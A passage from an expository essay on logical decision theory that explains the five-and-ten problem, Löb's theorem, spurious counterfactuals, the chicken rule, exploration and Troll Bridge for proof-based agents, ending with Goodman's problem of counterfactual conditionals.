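Another reader tried to write the whole decision as a set of axioms, including the rule that the agent never takes an action if another one leads to more. This made the axioms inconsistent. Suppose they imply that the agent takes action 2 and gets a million. Then it doesn't take action 1, so "if it takes action 1, it gets a billion" is vacuously true. By the rule, the agent doesn't take action 2. Nesov concluded that the rule connecting arguments to actions shouldn't be among the axioms from which the agent draws its arguments. The agent's program can still be among them, because it refers to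 what the agent has proved, and requiring a conditional to be proved is stricter than requiring it to be true.

### The five-and-ten problem

That stricter condition doesn't remove the danger. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, in which the agent cares only about money. The world's program could hardly be simpler:

- U(): if A()=10, return 10. If A()=5, return 5.

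The agent's program is:

- A(): for a limited time, look for a proof that taking the 5 leads to x and taking the 10 leads to y, written as the two material conditionals A()=5 → U()=x and A()=10 → U()=y. The candidates for x and y are 0, 5 and 10. On finding such a proof with x > y, return 5. If time runs out first, return 10.

Each program can refer to its own text and the other's through quining, a standard programming technique. If the search for proofs is long enough, the agent takes the 5 dollars. This is surprising because the agent takes the smaller bill only if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and one would expect no such proof to exist.

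The argument uses Löb's theorem: if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. The theory can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove. As an article in the review Inference explains, this is surprising because everything a sound theory proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every sentence P. One might therefore expect the theory to prove all of these.

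The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the theory proves "if S is provable, then P", and it also proves that S is provable, so it proves P. By assumption, the theory also proves "if P is provable, then P", so P follows. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. So S is provable, and hence P is too.

For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)". The argument then goes:

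1. Suppose P is provable within the agent's search limit.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of it. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5, and A()=5.
3. By the world's program, U()=5. So A()=5 → U()=5 is true.
4. A() returns only one number, so A()=10 is false. So A()=10 → U()=0 is true.
5. Lines 3 and 4 are the two halves of P, so P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only logic and the text of the two programs, so the theory can go through them too. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
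7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and returns 5. The world pays 5 dollars.

Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no limit on the length of proofs, but the agent limits the length of the proofs it searches. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result when the limit is large enough.

P contains a spurious conditional, "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved this conditional, and the conditional holds only because the agent rejects the 10. The genuine conditional A()=10 → U()=10 is also a theorem, and follows directly from the world's program. Together the two imply that A() isn't 10, which is true. So the theory refutes one of the agent's actions, as it did for the program that always returns Low. The text of the Low program determines its action directly, but the five-and-ten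 agent's program makes it take the 5 only once it finds a proof, and acting on that proof makes the spurious conditional true.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges line 2. An agent that stops at the first proof it can use might first find a proof that taking the 5 leads to 5 and taking the 10 leads to 10. It would then take the 10 and never get to P, so its theory would have to rule this out to derive line 2. The objection is fair for such an agent, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent doesn't stop at that proof, because x is smaller than y in it. The agent keeps searching and returns 10 only if the search ends without a proof in favour of the 5.

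### Search time and the length of proofs

More time doesn't help this agent, because if it finds the proof of P within a million steps, it will also find it within a billion. Checking its work wouldn't reveal a mistake either, because everything it has proved is true, including its prediction that taking the 5 leads to 5 dollars. If its search had been very short, it would have missed the proof and taken the 10 by default.

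Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to, and take whichever action is better according to the first proof it finds. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the 10, since the direct proof only requires reading two lines of the world's program.

But a more complicated world can make the honest proof much longer. Slepnev gave an example under his username in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it 2012). (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the theory that these agents are meant to make precise.) The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else, but runs a long calculation before paying the 10. An honest proof that action 1 is worse has to follow this calculation to the end. A spurious proof shows that the agent takes action 1, so it doesn't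 need to establish what the world would pay otherwise. If the honest proof takes a million lines and the spurious one ten thousand, a search that starts with short proofs reaches the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly, but still for a spurious reason.

The post's main result concerns a proof searcher that is bad by design. The agent receives a proof from a separate program Q, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. Let X be the sentence "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, and gives the agent only that proof. If X is provable, the agent therefore receives a valid proof of X and takes action 1, which makes X true. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could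 have had 10. Checking that proofs are valid is therefore not enough to protect an agent, because a supplier of valid proofs can still lead it to bad actions. The objection about search order doesn't apply here, since Q looks only for a proof of X.

It's less certain how often an ordinary search would go wrong by accident. A reader asked cousin_it whether one could write a world where an agent that searches proofs in order of length is sure to find a spurious one first, and he didn't know. Another reader made several attempts, one of which failed because the agent would have had to assume that its own axioms were consistent, which it can't prove. So we have a proof for the biased searcher and for the agent with a built-in default, but only a plausible argument for an agent that treats its actions alike and takes the shortest proof.

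A short proof of a conditional may not be a reliable sign that it is a genuine counterfactual. Garrabrant informally conjectured a connection between proof length and genuine counterfactuals, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case in which the formal condition holds and the consequent still doesn't seem to be a real consequence of the antecedent.

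Uncertainty about the world doesn't fix this either. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can go through the same reasoning within that 95%.

### What the argument needs

The derivation uses axioms that describe the agent's program, a material conditional, and an action that depends on what the agent proves. Removing any one of them blocks the derivation, but each is useful.

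Dmytry, a reader of cousin_it's post, proposed removing the agent's program from the axioms and treating A() as an unknown number. The theory can then no longer derive that the agent would return 5 if it found a proof of P. The axioms still include the world's program, so the theory proves that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. It can't prove that taking the 10 yields 0, because nothing in the axioms now excludes A()=10, so the agent takes the 10.

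The drawback is that the agent can't recognise its copies, because the theory needs the source code of both programs to prove A()=B() in the game against a copy. Dmytry replied that problems such as Newcomb's already mention "you", so the symbol A() is already in the right places. That is true of problems on paper, but only because someone has already marked the copies, which the proof search was supposed to make unnecessary.

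If we keep the agent's program but replace the material conditional, the argument fails at line 4. That line goes from "the agent doesn't take the 10" to "if it takes the 10, it gets 0", which is valid only for a conditional that is true whenever its antecedent is false.

Asking for likely truth instead of proof wouldn't help if the conditional were still material. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent consults a source of probabilities, which gives 99% to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, a mistake that doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. Both conditionals are now true, the one about action 1 only because the agent didn't take it. Somebody who graded the source by how often it gives high probability to falsehoods would find nothing wrong with it, even though the agent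 got 995 less than it would have from action 1.

The argument's last requirement is that what the agent proves determines what it does. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that returns 10 whatever it proves, because finding a proof of P wouldn't make it take the 5. Its theory proves that it takes the 10, and therefore also proves every conditional that starts with "if it takes the 5". The agent doesn't act on these conditionals, but it also doesn't choose its action based on consequences.

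*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the link to its simplest form. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. It drinks the coffee unless it can prove that it will kill itself, in which case it kills itself. A proof that it will kill itself would make that true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent kills itself. The rule is a bad one, since being able to prove that one will do something is no reason to do it. Yet a similar rule is implicit in the five-and-ten agent's program. If that agent can prove that it takes the 5, it can also prove that taking the 10 leads to 0, and so it takes the 5. *pitfalls with proofs* argues more generally that an agent is vulnerable if it goes along with proofs that it will take some action. One repair reverses the rule, so that the agent does whatever it has proved it won't do.

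### Replacing the equation for the action

We can also write the five-and-ten problem as a structural causal model. Let S be the result of the search, with S = 1 if the agent finds a proof in favour of the 5.

- S := 1 if the search finds a proof with x > y, and otherwise 0
- A := 5 if S = 1, and otherwise 10
- U := A

For a long search, the solution is S = 1, A = 5, U = 5. To evaluate taking the 10 dollars, we replace the second equation with A := 10 and leave the others as they are. The search still finds its proof, so S is still 1. S affected U only through the equation we replaced, so U is now 10. Under do(A=5), U is 5, so taking the 10 dollars is the better action.

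| | Payoffs the theory proves | Payoff under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Taking the 10 | 0, 5, 10 and every other number | 10 |

An agent that chose by these values would have a different equation for A, which would select the action with the higher payoff under intervention. As with the driver's habits in the road example, this wouldn't change the two payoffs. The agent takes the 10, and even though it can know in advance that it will, it still assigns a value of 5 to taking the 5.

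A reader of Slepnev's post asked what the proof search adds to this simpler method of replacing each call to the agent with a constant, running the world's program and keeping the constant that gives the best result. Slepnev answered, "Admittedly, not much", except that his agent would notice a second function that provably returns the same value. The simple method does better on the five-and-ten problem. But if the world contains a copy of the agent, someone using the simple method has to decide whether to replace the copy's output as well.

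Random choice can introduce an intervention implicitly. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant 2018), an earlier online version of Demski and Garrabrant's argument, the reader Gurkenglas suggested an agent that always takes the other bill with a tiny probability ε. Suppose it proves that taking the 5 leads to 5 and taking the 10 leads to 0. It then takes the 5 with probability 1 − ε, and its proof implies an average payoff of 5 − 5ε. Its actual average is 5 + 5ε, because taking the 10 pays 10. The proof's conclusion would therefore be false if the agent acted on it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

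Garrabrant replied with an example in which two agents with the same code each choose between the 5 and the 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability of taking the 10. If the agent reasons that its twin does the same as it does, its expected payoff is 5 + 5p, and it should take the 10. But by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes the 5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5p. The two formulas disagree. If the agent takes the 5 by default in such cases, so does the twin, which makes the proved statement true. Gurkenglas objected that the twin has random bits too, so nobody could prove what it will do.

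The dispute is about how those bits relate to each other. cousin_it had argued, about copies in general, that if all copies share one source of randomness, whoever set it up has told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, the agent still has to work out by logic how one copy's choice bears on the others. Garrabrant's own diagnosis was that private random bits, with a promise that they affect nothing else, give the agent a causal counterfactual that somebody has constructed for it.

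### Was it the wrong "if"?

A natural objection is that the five-and-ten problem is an artefact of using material conditionals. The agent needed to know what would happen if it took the 10, and its designers gave it a material conditional because proof searchers can handle those. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" then means only "the agent doesn't take the 10, or it gets 0", which is unsurprisingly a poor basis for choosing. On this view, most other ways of building an agent would avoid the mistake, and people, who don't reason with material conditionals, take the 10 without difficulty.

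The objection is correct about this particular agent. The argument goes wrong as practical reasoning at line 4, and the intervention gives the right answer by avoiding that line. But the objection doesn't give the agent a way to evaluate the "if" it should have used.

The right counterfactual looks easy to us because we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, as Demski and Garrabrant observed of decision problems in general. The agent can't observe how the world depends on its output. It is part of the world, and it can derive from its own code that it takes the 5. The supposition that this same code returns 10 is a counterlogical, so the agent needs a rule for what else to change. The causal model had such a rule only because we gave A its own equation and chose to replace that one. A physical version of the rule would keep the present state of the world and replace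 only the agent's future self with one that has decided differently. That works for the two bills, but in the game against a copy it leaves the copy's choice unchanged, so the agent defects again.

People don't obviously have a general rule either. Demski describes a person who knows that she'll take the 10-dollar bill and wonders what would happen if she took the 5. If she thinks only about the bills, she concludes that she'd get 5 dollars. If she also thinks about herself, she may conclude something absurd, for instance that she would have to be blind. That conclusion does her no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd forecast is about the better option and keeps the agent from ever taking it.

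A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* states the difficulty without relying on proofs. An agent that takes the 10 has presumably considered a world in which it takes the 5. In that world, some reasoning led it to the 5, and the agent needs a view about what that reasoning was and what else it would imply. Changing the meaning of "if" doesn't settle this. An agent that ignores the question can still choose correctly between two bills, but in a world with a copy of the agent, the copy goes through that reasoning too.

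## Repairs that keep the proof search

The five-and-ten agent rejects the 10 because its theory proves that it won't take the 10. The most direct repair is to prevent the theory from ever proving that the agent won't take an available action. The agent can then still recognise its copies by reading source code and searching for proofs.

### The chicken rule

In 2011 Nesov proposed that an agent should immediately perform any action that its theory rules out. Slepnev built this rule into a complete design in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). With S as the agent's theory, the program A() does the following:

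1. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a at once.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If there is an action without such a theorem, stop with an error.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

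If S is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, it can't refute any action. If it did, step 1 would make the agent return the first refuted action on the list, say a. S would then have proved A()≠a although A()=a, so one of its theorems would be false.

S can prove from the world's program alone that taking the 5 leads to 5 and taking the 10 leads to 10. If it also proved that taking the 10 leads to 0, the two theorems about the 10 would together imply A()≠10. A sound theory can't prove A()≠10 here, so the agent finds exactly one payoff for each bill and takes the 10. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem fails because a proof of the spurious conditional no longer makes the agent take the 5. S would use that proof to derive A()≠10, and the agent would respond by taking the 10, unless S also proved A()≠5.

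If the theory is sound, step 1 never triggers, so it never causes the agent to take a terrible action.

Consistency isn't enough for this. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a theory that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The new theory proves that it proves everything, and therefore that step 1 returns the first action on the list. So it proves that the agent doesn't take the second action, and the agent then takes it.

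### What the rule needs

To get past step 1, the agent has to know that no refutation of any length exists. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine for every program whether it ever stops, which no computer can do. A program that searches for a proof stops exactly when a proof exists, so the oracle can answer every question in steps 1 and 2.

A real program can apply the rule with a limit, for instance by looking for refutations of at most a million lines. S then refutes the actions the agent doesn't take, since S can prove every step of the agent's computation, but these proofs are all longer than the limit. For this version S only needs to be consistent, because it can also prove which action the agent took. The limit in step 1 has to be larger than the limit in step 2. Otherwise the agent might find a spurious conditional in step 2 after missing, in step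 1, the slightly longer refutation that follows from it.

Slepnev disliked such limits because they are arbitrary constants that nobody can derive from the world's program. With the oracle, if S can prove what the payoffs are, the agent returns the action that S proves is best. The agent also doesn't need anyone to mark its copies. If somebody scrambles the world's program, but S can prove that the scrambled version is equivalent to the original, the agent makes the same choice.

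A reader suggested instead classifying "if P then Q" as silly when "not P" or Q has a proof shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which brings back the problem with Löb's theorem. The chicken rule with an oracle doesn't depend on proof length.

But it can stop an agent from recognising a near-copy. Suppose two players in the earlier game, in which both get 2 if they cooperate, have the same program except that in step 1 one checks cooperation first and the other checks defection first. Neither ever acts on step 1, so the difference has no effect. But S can't prove its own consistency, and if S were inconsistent, step 1 would make one player cooperate and the other defect. So S can't prove that the players act alike, or that cooperating leads to 2.

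Games between players with different payoffs are harder still. Step 2 often finds no payoff for some actions in these games, and Slepnev didn't claim to have a good solution.

### Agents that know their search order

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines what happens without the rule. The agent has a halting oracle and reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA). For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. PA can describe all of this, including the order.

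For each action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. PA always proves the conditional with the true payoff. If PA also proves one with a false payoff, it proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and therefore proves every conditional about that action. The agent then records the first payoff on the list, because it checks that one first.

Here is what the result implies for the two bills if the possible payoffs are 0, 1, 5 and 10:

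| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 10 | 0 | the 5 |
| 0 | 1 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 |

The top row repeats the five-and-ten argument. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and take the 5, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. In general, the agent takes the 5 if the 5's true payoff and the first payoff tried for the 5 are both higher than the first payoff tried for the 10.

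This argument fails in the third row. If PA refuted both actions, the agent would record 0 for the 5 and 1 for the 10, and take the 10. PA can't rule out that case, so it can't show that a refutation of taking the 10 would be correct.

Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent is guaranteed to take the best available action, whatever the true payoffs are, only if its search starts with the best possible payoff for every action. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would then credit that action with the best payoff and so have a reason to take it. This is the chicken rule in another form, and the paper concludes that an agent must play chicken to guarantee the best result. The theorem covers agents that reason purely by deduction and know their own search order, so it doesn't rule out a different kind of agent that succeeds without the rule.

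Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the conclusion. An agent that plays chicken deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it's unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program.

### Harmless spurious conditionals

In the third row of the table, the agent chooses correctly but still accepts a spurious conditional. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, the agent records 0 for the 5 and either 1 or 10 for the 10, so it takes the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the agent records that taking the 5 would lead to 0. The correct figure is 5, but the mistake does no harm because the 5 is still the worse option. A repair can therefore leave some spurious conditionals in place, provided they can't change the choice.

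Benja Fallenstein and others used this in a version of the agent written in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a theory can prove. The agent considers the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if it finds none. The agent and the world are now formulas that can refer to each other, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a system has a solution. A computer can decide every question in this logic, so researchers can calculate what the agent does even though no computer could run its unlimited search.

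There is a short proof that this agent chooses well, which needs three assumptions:

- The payoff depends only on the action, and the theory can prove this.
- The theory is strong enough to prove what the best action leads to.
- The theory is sound.

Suppose the best available payoff is 10. For some specific action, the theory proves that taking it leads to 10, so the search ends with a conditional whose stated payoff is at least 10. The agent takes the action in that conditional. Because the theory is sound, the conditional is true, and the agent gets 10.

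The proof does not constrain the values of the other actions. If the agent tests the 10-dollar bill first, its theory can prove that it takes the 10, and therefore that taking the 5 leads to 10 dollars. The agent chooses correctly despite being wrong about the 5.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) applies similar reasoning to an agent with a time limit. This agent looks for lower bounds, theorems of the form A()=a → U()≥u, and takes the action with the highest bound it has proved. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent can search for long enough, it proves that taking only the second box yields at least a million. The action it chooses therefore has a proven bound of at least a million, and if the theory is sound, this bound is true. Taking both boxes can't yield that much, so the agent takes only the second.

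These repairs protect the agent's choice, but they don't provide a definite and correct value for each action. An agent asked how much worse taking the 5 would have been might give any answer.

The second assumption is also more demanding than it looks. For each decision problem written in this logic, some extension of PA is strong enough, and adding an axiom that excludes enough levels of inconsistency is sufficient. But no single extension is strong enough for all problems. For any agent D, the world can run a copy of D and pay 10 for every action except the one D takes. The problem seems fair because the payoff depends only on the action, yet D gets nothing, while a simple program that always takes some other action gets 10. Giving D a stronger theory creates a new agent, for which we can construct a new problem of the same kind.

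The first assumption fails when the world reacts to what somebody can prove about the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone. The agent in provability logic then takes its default action. The researchers who studied this case first derived the wrong answer on a whiteboard and found the mistake only after a computer program gave a different one.

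### Uncertainty about one's own action

Another approach lets the agent be uncertain about what it will do, so that the ratio formula gives a value for every action. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because the value found by conditioning on an action also reflects whatever might actually cause the agent to take it.

We can see this by adding numbers to the example of the robot that avoids the right-hand path. Suppose the left path has a utility of 5, and the right path has a utility of 10 for a robot in working order. An undamaged robot always goes left. With probability one in a million, a cosmic ray damages the robot's circuits, and it then goes right and crashes, for a utility of −100.

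- Given that the robot goes right, its expected payoff is −100.
- Under do(right), its expected payoff is 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 100, or about 10.

Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that conditions on having taken the better action would even expect to want to pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

Random exploration fixes this case. If the robot goes right at random on one trip in a thousand, undamaged robots account for about 999 of every 1,000 trips to the right, and the expected payoff given "right" rises to about 9.9. The robot can also learn this payoff from experience, without a model of its circuits.

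Exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, as we can see by weakening the rule one step at a time:

1. If the theory refutes an action, take it.
2. If an action has probability zero, take it.
3. If an action has a probability below some small number ε, take it.
4. With probability ε, take an action at random.

Each version keeps the agent from being too sure of what it will do. The last two also give it experience of every action. Demski and Garrabrant require the exploration to be unpredictable because a robot that knew which trips were experiments could apply their results only to experiments and learn nothing about ordinary trips.

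Their job applicant, whose source code the interviewer can read, shows how exploration can go wrong. Suppose the security guard job it applies for pays 100 and theft brings in another 50. An applicant that is honest apart from rare random experiments gets the job, and its records accurately show 100 for honesty and 150 for theft. But if it concludes that it should steal and changes its policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and reject it, so it will earn nothing.

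The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor's copy of it explore independently. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes, but each of the two programs has a small probability p of choosing at random instead. When the agent takes only the second box, the copy has probably still chosen both. The expected payoff is then p/2 × 1,000,000, while taking both boxes yields the same amount plus 1,000. If the agent and its copy shared their random bits, taking only the second box would be worth 1,000,000 and taking both would be worth 1,000. So exploration gives every action a definite value, but that value depends on how the designer correlates the two programs' random bits.

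### Troll Bridge

An agent can also be uncertain without any randomness, because there are mathematical sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. A reasoner with logical uncertainty assigns probabilities to these sentences. Logical induction, for example, treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner like this may not know what its own program will return, so it can condition on each action and compare the results.

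Troll Bridge is a problem for such agents as well as for those that rely on proof. The results are Sam Eisenstat's, and Demski developed them into a series of examples. An agent wants to get across a river. It can cross by a bridge, or it can take a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. The payoffs are:

| | The troll does nothing | The troll blows up the bridge |
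|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Go through the stream | 0 | 0 |

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so an agent that relied on it could prove that any action was good.

Let the agent cross if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise go through the stream. This rule already contains the chicken rule, because a refutation of crossing would also prove that crossing leads to 10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument, which PA can follow, goes:

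1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its program, PA then proves that crossing leads to 10.
3. The agent can't get both −10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is B. So if PA proves B, then B is true.
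7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing leads to 10, so the agent goes through the stream and gets 0. The agent is certain that the bridge would have blown up, although the troll's condition, that PA is inconsistent, is false.

The chicken rule doesn't help because PA doesn't refute crossing. Adding "the agent crosses" to PA gives a consistent theory, as the rule guarantees. But this theory, which is the agent's picture of what would happen if it crossed, proves that the agent's own logic, PA, is inconsistent.

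### Versions with probabilities

An agent restricted to proofs is arguably right to stay off the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent can't prove that. An agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take the risk. If it thinks that it would cross for a bad reason with probability q, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, which is positive when q is below one half.

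But an agent that computes its expectations from conditional probabilities also refuses to cross. Suppose it gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes and probability 1 to everything that PA proves. Under the chicken rule for probabilities, it crosses if crossing has probability 0 and goes through the stream if going through the stream has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or the stream if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability 0.

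Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses. If crossing had a positive probability, the agent would have expected −10 from it and 0 from the stream, and wouldn't have crossed. So crossing had probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. So, as before, if PA proves B, then B is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent is therefore certain that crossing leads to −10.

The agent never uses the calculation with q. It would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, and however confident it was beforehand in its own reasoning. The rule that ties go to the stream also matters little. If ties went to the bridge, the troll could blow up the bridge after ties as well, and the proof would still work.

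A reader objected that an agent with limited time might not have found the proof of B. It could then cross because of a sensible estimate, and "it crossed" would no longer imply "crossing had probability 0". Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. He reports that an exploring agent that uses logical induction and meets the bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, collecting its 10 points, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He doesn't give the derivation, and another reader doubted that the argument would hold under a careful treatment of how long "eventually" is. The result is therefore firm for an idealised agent that respects every theorem, but less certain for one that is still searching for proofs.

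Random exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll counts a random crossing as a bad reason and blows up the bridge. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logic might also learn from these explosions to avoid the bridge. But if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it will cross deliberately, find that the bridge holds, and keep crossing. The agent that reasons about its own logic refuses to cross, whatever its initial estimate.

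### Is the refusal a mistake?

One can defend the agent by retelling the proof informally. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. That requires proving that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Each step is correct, so somebody who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

Demski objects that an agent choosing what to do shouldn't reason like this onlooker. He compares an agent who does to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she expects the move to fail and doesn't make it. The move looks bad only because she assumes that she would have to be a bad player to make it. She should work out what the move leads to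 before deciding whether it is bad.

The defence seems good enough for the agent restricted to proofs, since that agent had no acceptable argument for crossing. It works less well for the agent with probabilities, which could weigh the risk but lost that ability by treating its own crossing as evidence that its reasoning had failed. The robot on the left-hand path made the same mistake about cosmic rays. B is true, but it is a material conditional about an agent that doesn't cross, so we can't infer from it whether the bridge would have held.

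The chicken rule is partly responsible for the failure in Troll Bridge. In the version with probabilities, the rule supplies the bad reason that the troll is waiting for. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020) describes this as a choice between two pitfalls. An agent that goes along with a proof that it will take some action is open to spurious proofs, while one that is willing to defy such proofs is open to Troll Bridge if it also derives its counterfactuals from conditionals. Dropping the rule would do more harm than good, because ordinary spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls that can read source code.

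### Loosening the link to proof

Casper presents Demski's proposal to give up the assumption that counterfactuals must agree with conditionals. Under that assumption, if the agent believes "if I crossed, the bridge would blow up", and it does cross, then the bridge blows up. Demski's "subjective" counterfactuals don't have to obey this within a supposition, so the agent may suppose that PA proves B and still keep its earlier estimate of the value of crossing, for instance 9. It could then cross because 9 is more than 0, which is a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument no longer shows that B would be true if PA proved it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

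The difficulty is explaining where the 9 comes from. In the original design, the proofs were supposed to supply the value of each action. The agent now needs another source for these values, and a reason to trust them when a proof conflicts with them.

An agent might also escape by following logic only loosely, so that a proof doesn't move its probabilities all the way to 1. Demski thinks this is unprincipled, because bringing beliefs closer to what one can prove is normally an improvement, but here it would make an agent that crosses stop crossing. Others would keep the proofs strict but have the agent prove things about a version of itself with its action fixed in advance.

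*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) studies when a probabilistic agent would preserve its own properties over time, which bears on Benson-Tilsen's doubt about whether an agent would keep its chicken rule. Earlier research on this question looked at agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues sketch basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. But whether an agent trusts its own future design is a separate question from what it forecasts for an action it won't take, and Troll Bridge shows that moving from proof to probability doesn't by itself make that forecast reasonable.

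## Which axiom is given up when the action contradicts them

The chicken rule and similar rules are meant to stop an agent's theory from ruling out an action. An agent can instead accept that its axioms contradict the action and remove one of the axioms before supposing that it takes the action, but it then has to choose which one to remove. Philosophers debated this choice decades before anyone designed a proof-based agent.

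### Goodman's problem

Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, treated a counterfactual as a compressed argument. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if "it lit" follows from the supposition that I struck it, the laws of nature, and suitable facts about the situation, such as the presence of oxygen.

The difficulty is in the word "suitable". We can't keep every fact, because one of the facts is that I didn't strike the match. We can't even keep every fact that is consistent with striking it. "I didn't strike the match, or it turned to gold" is true because I didn't strike the match, and it is consistent with my striking it. But if we keep this sentence and suppose that I struck the match, it follows that the match turned to gold. The spurious conditional in the five-and-ten problem arises in the same way. "The agent doesn't take the 10, or it gets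 0" is true, and if we keep it and suppose that the agent takes the 10, it follows that the agent gets 0.

Suppose we allow only plain facts, without any "or". The match is dry, and it isn't burning. By law, a dry match burns when somebody strikes it in these conditions. Each fact is consistent with this law and the supposition that somebody struck the match, but the two facts together are not. If we keep the fact that the match is dry, it would have lit. If we keep the fact that it isn't burning, it would have been wet.

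If we keep only the facts that would still have been true had I struck the match, our test relies on counterfactuals, the kind of sentence it was supposed to explain. It lets us keep the fact that the match was dry, because it would still have been dry, but not the fact that it was unlit, because it wouldn't still have been unlit. Whether the match would still have been unlit is the question we started with.

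The laws raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two true generalisations. All gold is malleable, so if that piece of metal were gold, it would be malleable. Every Canadian parent of quintuplets in the first half of the twentieth century was named Dionne, but it doesn't follow that Jones, a Canadian, would have been named Dionne if he had had quintuplets then. Laws are often distinguished from coincidences by whether they support counterfactuals, but this is circular if we need the laws to evaluate the counterfactuals. The driver who takes the detour whenever the road is wet has a coincidence of this kind in its records. Every trip it has made on the direct road had a payoff of 10, but all of those trips were on dry days, so they don't show what the payoff would be on a wet day.

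### Keeping as many premises as possible

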